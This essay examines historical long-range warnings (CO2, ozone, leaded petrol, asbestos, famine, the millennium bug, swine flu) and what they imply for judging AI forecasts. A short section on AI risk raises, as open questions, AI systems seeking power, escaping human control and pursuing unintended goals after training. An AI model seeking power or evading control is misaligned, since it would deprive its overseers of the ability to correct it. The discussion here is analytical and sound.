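In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He wanted to know whether anyone could do useful safety work decades before such AI existed, so he asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to examine past attempts to plan that far ahead. They published their emails in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013).

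Sinick likewise judged that Arrhenius was right about the physics but wrong "by a huge margin" about how quickly emissions would grow, and wrong about the benefits of warming. People mostly ignored Arrhenius, but if they had believed him and burned more coal for the good of humanity, they would have done harm. Sinick found this discouraging and counted the case as evidence against the usefulness of predicting the distant future.

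One case is weak evidence, and Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, not planning for the twentieth century. MIRI acknowledged in its summary that it had studied only a few cases and could not yet answer its main questions with confidence. But Sinick's point about value is important, since a reader who trusted Arrhenius on everything because he was right about the physics would have drawn the wrong practical conclusion.

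The emails also show how easily a careful person can misjudge a forecast by judging the forecaster instead. Sinick suggested discounting Ångström's criticism because Arrhenius seemed the more accomplished scientist. That gave the right answer in 1900, but in 1938 the same rule would have favoured Sir George Simpson over Callendar. Sinick also dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, partly because its authors were no older than about 31 and mostly lacked a track record. Muehlhauser pressed him to check what the book claimed. After reading most of it, Sinick reversed his opinion and praised its standards. The book's main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially.

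Sinick was harsher about the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who believed that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Wiener tried to interest trade unions from the mid-1940s, and in 1949 Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers, was receptive. Sinick thought Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust and underestimated how much growth and automation would help the poor. According to MIRI's summary, better reasoning would probably have produced much better predictions even at the time.

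Yet Sinick also doubted that Wiener had made a falsifiable prediction, and MIRI conceded that mass unemployment might still come. "Naive" is therefore a criticism of Wiener's reasoning rather than his accuracy, since he gave no date by which to check the forecast. In 1960 Wiener warned that people would program machines in ways that had unintended, destructive results, too fast for anyone to understand and stop them. This warning is closer to present worries about AI, but Sinick found it too vague to score.

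### How growth shortens the doubling time

Arrhenius's mistake about speed came mostly from one assumption. Suppose the coal burned in the first year adds 0.001 of the carbon dioxide already in the air, a fraction *f* of each year's addition stays there, and emissions grow at a yearly rate *g*. After *T* years, the gas that has stayed in the air amounts to 0.001*f* × (e^(*gT*) − 1) ÷ *g* of the original stock. The stock has doubled when this equals 1, which happens after

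*T* = ln(1 + *g* ÷ (0.001*f*)) ÷ *g* years.

If emissions do not grow, the doubling time is 1 ÷ (0.001*f*). The table uses *f* = 0.5, which is close to the modern estimate, and *f* = 1/6, which follows from Arrhenius's belief that the sea would absorb five-sixths of the gas.

| Yearly growth in emissions | Years to double if half stays in the air | Years to double if one-sixth stays |
|---|---|---|
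| none | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 304 | 411 |
| 2% | 186 | 240 |
| 4% | 110 | 137 |

These figures are illustrative because real emissions did not grow at a steady rate and people also released carbon dioxide by clearing forests. At 2% growth, the formula gives a 2026 concentration 31% above that of 1896, less than the actual rise.

Arrhenius's estimate of three thousand years falls within the range for constant emissions. His error about the oceans triples the answer if emissions are constant, but adds only 54 years at 2% growth. He would have expected a doubling around the year 3900 if he had got the oceans right and still assumed constant emissions, and around 2136 if he had got the oceans wrong but assumed 2% growth.

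Coal production was rising as he wrote, so he could have tested his assumption of constant emissions without any new physics. Callendar made the same mistake in his projections, although *The Sky is Rising!* credits him with seeing, two decades before Revelle, that the oceans would take up carbon dioxide slowly. Revelle's 1957 projections also held emissions constant.

Most later forecasters made the opposite error and projected more carbon dioxide than actually accumulated. By the 1970s they had seen decades of rapid growth and expected it to continue.

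### Scoring Callendar and the climate models

Callendar's measurements have held up better than his projections. Hawkins and Jones found a correlation of 0.81 between his yearly land temperatures and a modern series, where 1 would be a perfect match. His 1961 update, which used many more stations, reached 0.92. As few as 50 well-spaced stations can give a reliable yearly average for the world, so he did not need thousands.

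Callendar's explanation of the warming was less secure. Hawkins and Jones think he was slightly lucky that natural causes had added to the trend, since this made it easier to detect. Climate Lab Book attributes the pause in warming after 1940 mainly to tiny particles that reflect sunlight, many of them from the same fuels that release carbon dioxide. Wealthy countries cut this pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and the warming resumed. Callendar had the right mechanism for carbon dioxide, but he left out the cooling effect of these particles, which was strong enough to hide the warming from carbon dioxide for decades.

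There is a larger sample of forecasts from the computer age. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for papers published before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They applied the two tests that Supran and colleagues later used on Exxon's projections. One compares projected and observed warming over time, which tests mechanism and speed together, and the other compares warming per unit of extra heating, which tests the mechanism almost on its own.

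Ten of the 17 projections agreed with measured warming over time, four were too warm, and three were too cool. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the extra heating, 14 agreed. They also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of heating |
|---|---|---|
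| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The NASA scientist James Hansen presented his 1988 warming projection to Congress, and critics still cite it as a failure. His middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, mostly because he expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases that also trap heat). His model of how temperature responds to greenhouse gases was therefore much more accurate than his forecast of when the warming would come.

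J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection made two errors that nearly cancelled. Like several others of that decade, it assumed that the air warms at once when carbon dioxide rises, which made the projected warming too large because the oceans delay it. It also left out every other greenhouse gas, which made the projected warming too small. A reader who checked only the temperatures would have rated Mitchell's projection above Hansen's, even though its physics was poorer.

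The average score was 0.69 on both tests, which is impressive for models that scientists began to build while the world seemed to be cooling. But nobody could have calculated these scores in 1983, because the oldest projection was only 13 years old, and natural variation over so short a period can hide a trend or look like one. Officials had to judge the models as Charney's group had in 1979, by their physics and by whether independent groups agreed.

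Neither test measures how good or bad the predicted outcome would be. A model can correctly predict warming of 0.2°C per decade without showing whether farmers can adapt to it, which was the question the Academy passed to Schelling.

### How early anyone could have detected the warming

Callendar looked for the human effect in surface temperatures, where it was hard to find. *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if scientists had had modern instruments in 1860, they could have found it by about 1885 in the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 15 to 50 km up.

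Carbon dioxide warms the lower air but cools the stratosphere, as Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted in 1967. A brighter Sun would tend to warm both, so cooling above and warming below is good evidence of a human cause. Natural variation is also small in the upper stratosphere, which makes a human effect easier to detect there. A later study used nine climate models to simulate what instruments would have recorded and find when the human pattern would have stood out from natural changes. With good measurements over the northern mid-latitudes alone, it would have been detectable by 1894.

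Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* explains that carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 ppm between 1860 and 1899, but this was enough to cool the stratosphere measurably. In the lower atmosphere, where people live, human influence became detectable only in the second half of the twentieth century.

The historian James Fleming objected in *Counterfactual history* (2025), calling such scenarios "merely entertaining" and comparing this one to giving the Confederacy modern weapons. Global monitoring of the upper air began only in the 1940s, with weather balloons. Fleming is right that the result cannot be held against anyone in 1885, or against the meteorologists who doubted Callendar.

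The study is more useful for showing how little a lack of visible harm proves. Humans were affecting the climate for decades before the effect appeared in the records people were keeping. The doubters of 1938 were right that Callendar had not found a clear human signal in surface temperatures, but that was not a good reason to conclude that there was no effect.

The researchers think earlier knowledge could conceivably have led to earlier action, but that depends on what people would have thought of the news. Proof in 1894 might have encouraged people like Arrhenius and Nernst, who liked the idea of a warmer planet.

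### Whether scientists err towards caution

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that climate scientists tend to underestimate future changes, though critics often accuse them of exaggeration. The paper called this bias "erring on the side of least drama". It reviewed comparisons of IPCC forecasts with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases released by thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the air.

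Their best example is the IPCC's 2007 forecast of sea level. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The IPCC could not calculate how the flow of ice would speed up, so it left out that effect and forecast a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. It explained the omission, but anyone who read only the numbers would have assumed the effect was zero. Some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

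Brysse and colleagues attribute this caution to scientific norms of restraint, which lead researchers to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Fear of criticism may also contribute. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was right, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form over the Arctic in 2011.

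The evidence for a general bias is thin, however. *Science is the Shortcut* (2013), a critique by an editorial board member of the journal that published the paper, counted 11 forecasts in it, of which five were accurate, five were too low and one was too high. If misses were equally likely in either direction, at least five of six would be too low about 11% of the time. The six misses are also not independent, since melting ice and rising seas are related. The critique also notes that the IPCC made 2,744 findings in 2007 alone, and that a former IPCC chairman said the known mistakes in that report all seemed to overstate the danger.

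Hausfather and colleagues found that the models' temperature projections were not systematically too high or too low. If scientists are too cautious, the problem seems to lie more in effects they cannot yet calculate, such as the flow of ice, than in the warming itself. This gives readers reason to check what each official forecast leaves out, but no grounds for adding a fixed amount to all of them.

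### Forecasts of AI

Unlike Arrhenius, early AI researchers expected change to come too quickly. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good, who first argued that a machine smarter than people could design still smarter ones, thought such a machine would probably exist by 2000. The site collects failed predictions, so it cannot show how often AI forecasts fail, but these leading figures were decades too early.

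Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several sources, including superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd also scored his own forecasts, including one for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems.

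| Forecaster | Direction of error | Forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers | Too slow | Their median date for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics was about 2054, and AI had solved hundreds by October 2026 |
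| Todd | Too slow | He expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast | What they expected within six months took six to 18 |
| *AI 2027* | Slightly too fast | Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He did not know in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores grow on the tests. In the early stages, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of points every year will guess too low. Arrhenius made a similar mistake when he multiplied one year's coal use by the number of years.

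"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual result of 40.7%. The median was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Those forecasters were much more accurate on mathematics than Todd, who was more optimistic than most others on his panel. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but these totals do not show whether the misses predicted progress that was too fast or too slow.

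Todd had also argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in the result, although the test scores and revenues are easy to check. The short period is a more serious limit. Forecasts over these eighteen months underestimated the pace of AI progress, but some famous forecasts in earlier decades overestimated it, so the record does not establish which way the next ones will err. Climate forecasters also went from expecting too little carbon dioxide to expecting too much.

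Most forecasters, Todd among them, correctly expected that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic output or employment. AI's abilities and its effects on society have changed at different speeds, so a forecaster can be right about the timing of one and wrong about the other.

### Why accuracy about capability says little about catastrophe

The forecasts Todd scored are mostly about test results, revenue and use at work. They cover what AI can do and how soon, but not whether advanced AI will be disastrous. A forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide fairly well, but told people to look forward to it. Likewise, AI company leaders and risk advocates who were right about progress could be wrong about its benefits or dangers.

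A good record of forecasting AI capability adds little support to Carlsmith's six-step argument for AI risk. Only the first step, that powerful AI becomes possible and affordable, is mainly about capability. If each step has a probability of 80%, making the first one certain raises the probability that all six hold only from 26% to 33%. At 60% for each step, it rises from about 5% to 8%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether AI systems will seek power and whether people can stop them.

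Speed does have some bearing on those later steps, because people have less time to find and correct bad objectives if capable systems arrive sooner than expected, just as faster growth in fuel use left less time to replace coal. Forecasters who expected slower AI progress may therefore have overestimated the time available for safety work. But having less time makes preparation more urgent only if the danger is real, and the speed of progress cannot establish that.

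Vipul Naik, whom Sinick consulted in 2013, made the related point that long-range models often give modest predictions for the near future and bold ones for the distant future, so early success is poor evidence for the bold ones. Forecasts of AI catastrophe follow this pattern. An advocate may predict that test scores will rise steadily for five years and that people will then permanently lose control of AI. Five years of rising scores would support the predicted trend but not the loss of control, because a sceptic who accepts the trend and expects people to keep control would have predicted the same rise. The two forecasts can be tested against each other before the outcome only if they differ on something observable sooner, such as how often AI systems pursue unintended goals after developers have tried to train that behaviour out of them.

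## Other warnings, heeded, ignored and mistaken

Carbon dioxide emissions had an uncertain timetable for harm, countless producers, effects that nobody could see, and no cheap substitute for the fuels that caused them. Because all of these features were present at once, the history of carbon dioxide alone cannot show which of them delayed action. Other hazards had only some of these features, and governments responded to them at very different speeds.

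### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of the ozone in the stratosphere, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were safe to breathe and hardly reacted with anything. Because they react so little, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something removes it.

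Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but the response began within a year. In 1975 Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans, and the wax maker S. C. Johnson gave them up. The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Spray cans accounted for about half of CFC use, and other propellants were cheap. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam, where their use kept growing.

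Further research sometimes weakened the case for action. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984. An official who had waited for better estimates would have concluded in 1984 that there was less to worry about. Then in May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this hole, which depends on reactions on ice clouds that Molina and Rowland had not considered.

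In September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. These binding international limits still came 13 years after the warning, and they were too weak. CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years, so the harm depends on how much has accumulated, as it does with carbon dioxide. The EPA had calculated that stopping the build-up would take a cut of about 85%. In 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

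This was still much faster than the response to carbon dioxide, mainly because CFCs were easier to give up. Five companies made them in the United States, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling, and it could expect to sell them itself. Skin cancer frightened people, and satellite maps showed them the ozone hole. The EPA also estimated that the benefits to Americans alone would be more than a hundred times the costs, so the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did.

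Scientific uncertainty does not explain the difference. The Carter administration banned CFC spray cans in 1978 and subsidised synthetic fuel from coal two years later, although forecasts of ozone loss were at least as unstable as forecasts of warming. Organised doubt does not fully explain it either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists ozone with tobacco, acid rain and climate change as cases in which industry cast doubt on a risk and demanded more evidence. CFC makers did this for years, but they accepted regulation once they had substitutes to sell.

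### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

Leaded petrol also came from a few companies and had a substitute, yet the delay was far longer. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking. They knew that ethanol does too, but they could not patent it. Sales of leaded petrol began in 1923, despite objections from public health scientists, who pointed out that lead was a well-known poison.

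In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for the following May, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol, suspended sales. Frank Howard of Ethyl told the conference that the additive was an apparent "gift of God", and that the industry could not abandon it merely because of fears about what might happen. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about exhaust fumes in city streets than about factory accidents. He expected the poisoning to develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

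Cumming appointed a committee, which had about seven months to reach a conclusion. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee knew that a longer study might find otherwise and asked the government to continue the research, but Congress never funded it. Sales had already resumed before anyone could have completed a longer study.

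A seven-month study could not have detected the harm Henderson described. The government treated its result as permission to sell, which left critics to prove that leaded petrol was dangerous instead of requiring Ethyl to prove it was safe. For the next forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. Kehoe said he would change his mind if someone showed him evidence of harm, but hardly anyone else had the money to look for it.

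In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no connection with the industry, argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The EPA ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973. By then car makers also wanted unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution rules. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

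### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was harming workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. In 1906 a London doctor told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died of scarred lungs. The government did not commission a proper survey until the late 1920s. It found lung scarring in about a quarter of 363 workers, and rules to control dust followed in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report.

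Those rules covered only some jobs and did nothing about cancer, which researchers linked firmly to asbestos in 1955 and 1960. The cancers usually appear decades after a worker first breathes the fibres, so a factory could be giving many of its young employees a fatal disease while they still seemed healthy. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

Deane was doing the job the government employed her to do, so disciplinary gatekeeping is a poor explanation for the delay. Diffuse benefits do not explain it well either, because the people at risk were identifiable and worked in the dusty buildings. But they had little power over their employers, and many had left by the time they fell ill.

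Asbestos and leaded petrol are both case studies in a pair of European Environment Agency reports, one covering 14 hazards in 2001 and the other titled *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors of the 2001 report asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did. The agency concluded that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm had helped to delay action in most of the cases. The 1926 verdict on lead is a good example of such certainty. But nearly all the hazards in the first report turned out to be real, so it could not show how often similar certainty had been justified.

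### Counting false alarms

The editors of the 2001 report invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books by critics of regulation.

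For a case to count as false, a government had to have regulated the supposed danger, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger was not real. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
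| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a US decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored.

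Critics could reasonably reach a higher share of false alarms from the same list. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led British parents to refuse the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine, but it would count under the broader definition used here. If all 11 unregulated cases were false alarms and the 32 undecided ones are set aside, the share rises from 5% to 27%. That is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The evidence on some of the undecided cases has also changed since 2013. A review for the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

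A "real risk" may also be much smaller than the people who warned about it believed. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, although a government study found that most forests were not known to be suffering. The science writer Matt Ridley lists acid rain and thinning ozone with famine and the millennium bug as prophecies of doom. People will judge the acid rain warnings differently depending on whether they ask if there was any harm or if the harm was as bad as predicted.

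The larger problem is that neither kind of collection can show how often warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had attacked, and the 2001 report started from disasters. Nobody sampled all the warnings made in, say, 1970 and checked whether each one proved right.

### A false alarm that may have been a good decision

Swine flu shows that a mistaken warning can still deserve attention. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. New strains had appeared at low levels late in one flu season and returned as epidemics in the next. Two popular theories about flu cycles also implied that a major outbreak was due. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire country.

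The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss entirely, spending $135 million on it was justified as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the chance needed to be above about 7%. Many experts at the time would have put the chance higher.

That calculation leaves out harm from the vaccine. By mid-December health officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, Guillain-Barré syndrome, with six deaths. They suspended the programme after it had reached 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the government paid $83 million to people who sued.

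Ford's advisers could have taken a cheaper precaution. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The minutes record no real discussion of this, although David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, and a few others reportedly considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given the stakes, but they also think officials should have discussed such disagreements more openly.

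### Famine and the millennium bug

The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. According to HumbleDollar's *Doubt the Forecast* (2026), he said in 1970 that famine would kill 65 million Americans in the 1980s. The Hoover Institution notes that by 1974 he and his wife Anne had raised their worldwide forecast to a billion deaths. Famines killed a few million people in those two decades, none of them in the United States.

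Others besides Ehrlich predicted famine. Daily Maverick quotes a book by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, who called famine in poor countries inevitable and reported that the US Department of Agriculture expected the years of hunger to begin in 1985. The forecasts failed largely because new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had projected population growth into the future without doing the same for harvests.

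The Ehrlichs later claimed that the famines had not happened "partly because of *The Population Bomb* and similar warnings". *Green ground revisited*, a review in Times Higher Education, called this circular. The dates also weaken the claim for the book, since India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before Ehrlich published it. The claim is more plausible for "similar warnings", because earlier fears of hunger helped to attract funding for the plant breeding. Fear of overpopulation also had harmful effects. In 1976 and 1977 India sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure from officials.

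The same difficulty arises with the millennium bug. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so their programs would treat 2000 as 1900. The American programmer Robert Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the mid-1990s. The world then spent several hundred billion dollars, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That could mean the repairs worked or that they were mostly unnecessary.

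Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States on Y2K repairs and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was wasteful. But Russia and Italy relied less on computers, and all three countries used software that its makers had already repaired elsewhere. Some of the old programs that remained did fail. A laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The bug was real, but the predictions of social collapse would probably have been wrong even if the world had done much less to fix it.

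Before the deadline, Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, wrote sympathetically about the people who had warned of the bug. She thought the media ignore such warnings at first, which pushes alarmed people to make their warnings more dramatic until they sound foolish. If she was right, discounting a warning can make later versions of it less accurate.

### Clarke and Eddy's test for a sound warner

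Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, tried to separate sound warnings from foolish ones in *Warnings* (2017). They studied cases in which officials ignored experts who had correctly predicted disasters, including Hurricane Katrina and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. From these cases they drew 24 factors, grouped under the warner, the decision-makers, the issue and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, explains that Clarke and Eddy intended the list as an aid to judgement, not a formula.

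Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. In his view, a sound warner is an internationally recognised expert who argues from data and has typically never predicted a disaster before. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he adds that such people give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. The table applies these four criteria to the ozone and famine warnings.

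| Criterion | Molina and Rowland on ozone, 1974 | Ehrlich on famine, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expert in the field | Partly: chemists new to atmospheric science | Partly: a biologist who specialised in butterflies |
| Argues from data | Yes, though others had collected most of it | Partly: good on population, poor on farming |
| No earlier predictions of disaster | Yes | Yes in 1968, no by 1974 |
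| Invites others to disprove the claim | Yes: in 1976 they published a reaction that weakened their case | Partly: in 1980 he bet on rising metal prices, and lost |

The ozone warning does better, but not by enough to have settled the matter at the time. Ehrlich was a respected Stanford scientist. The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness Of Experts* (2019) notes that he drew on his knowledge of how animal populations outgrow their resources. That expertise was less relevant than it sounds, because people, unlike animals, can breed better wheat. The swine flu warning is an even harder test of the criteria. Sencer ran the country's main disease agency, had laboratory data and was not known for predicting disasters, so he would have met most of them. Callendar would have failed the first criterion, as Simpson pointed out in 1938. Requiring a warner to be a recognised expert in the field can turn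 into disciplinary gatekeeping.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied all 24 factors to the Madoff warnings, which were among the book's own examples of correct warnings, and concluded that those warnings deserved somewhat low priority. The reviewer, a professional investor, also pointed out that thousands of competent people warn about companies, and that most of their warnings are hard to tell apart from the few that come true.

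Clarke and Eddy mostly studied true warnings that officials had ignored, so their method invites hindsight selection. Suppose one warning in ten is true, and that 90% of true warners and 80% of mistaken ones argue from data. Learning that a warner argues from data then raises the chance that the warning is true only from 10% to 11%. Other factors, such as the warner's off-putting personality or the lack of a precedent for the event, help explain why officials ignore a warning but provide little evidence of whether it is correct.

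Clarke's own use of the method raises doubts about it. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he recommends listening to warnings of much faster sea level rise from James Hansen, whose 1988 testimony to Congress was broadly right. Clarke told the MIT audience in 2017 that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. A 6-metre rise by 2050 would now require about 25 cm a year, more than fifty times the present rate. Considering who is giving a warning can help a busy official decide which warnings to read first, but someone still has to check the claim.

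### What the cases have in common

The table counts the years from an early public warning to the first substantial official action. Gains and costs are those of prevention.

| Warning | Timing of harm | Who gains | Who pays | Substitute or remedy | Visible harm | Warner's field | Years to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1956 | Decades to centuries | Everyone, mostly later generations | Fuel producers and users | Expensive for decades | Little before the 1980s | Physics | 41, to the Kyoto Protocol |
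| Ozone, 1974 | Decades | Everyone, including people now alive | A few chemical companies and their customers | Cheap for spray cans, later for other uses | None until 1985 | Chemistry | 4 to the US spray-can ban, 13 to Montreal |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Slow, with no date | City dwellers, especially children | Ethyl and oil refiners | Ethanol, which was less profitable | Deaths in factories, nothing obvious in streets | Physiology | 48, to the first US cuts |
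| Asbestos, 1898 | Decades after exposure | Workers | Manufacturers and builders | Varied by use | Sick workers | Factory inspection | 33 to British dust rules, 101 to a full ban |
| Famine, 1968 | Within twenty years | People in poor countries | Donors, and families under pressure to have fewer children | Better crops | Some hunger already | Butterfly biology | Remedy already under way |
| Millennium bug, 1971 | Exact date | Computer owners and users | Computer owners | Repaired programs | None, but easy to test | Computing | About 25 |
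| Swine flu, 1976 | Next winter | Everyone in the country | Taxpayers | Vaccine | Twelve sick soldiers | Public health | Two months |

A few cases can disprove a general rule. An exact date does not guarantee early action, because organisations did not fix the millennium bug for more than twenty years. Some of that delay was sensible, since memory was expensive and programmers expected others to replace their programs before 2000. Having few producers and a known substitute does not guarantee early action either, as leaded petrol shows. A fast response is not evidence that a warning was sound, because the fastest response in the table was to a false alarm.

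Seven cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. Even if each of the six features before the last column had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the table contains at most seven. The cases are also famous, and historians may have remembered them because the delay was unusually long or the mistake unusually embarrassing.

Comparing similar cases is more informative. Ozone and carbon dioxide both involved invisible gases, global harm, computer forecasts and many of the same governments. They differed most in how many companies would have to change and how soon those companies could sell something else, so these are the most likely reasons governments acted faster on ozone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and power, and argues that a poorly matched precedent can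 still be useful if it shows why a policy that worked once would fail the next time.

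## When theory says to wait and when to act

Economists have worked out which assumptions justify accepting a warning but waiting to act on it. Some of the assumptions behind the advice to wait on carbon dioxide were defensible in 1983, but similar reasoning can also favour acting before the evidence is complete.

### Discounting

The simplest reason to wait is that the harm is far off. At a discount rate *r*, a harm of size *H* that happens in *t* years has a

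present value = *H* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*.

At a discount rate of 1%, 100 units of harm a century from now have a present value of about 37 units, compared with about 0.8 at 5%.

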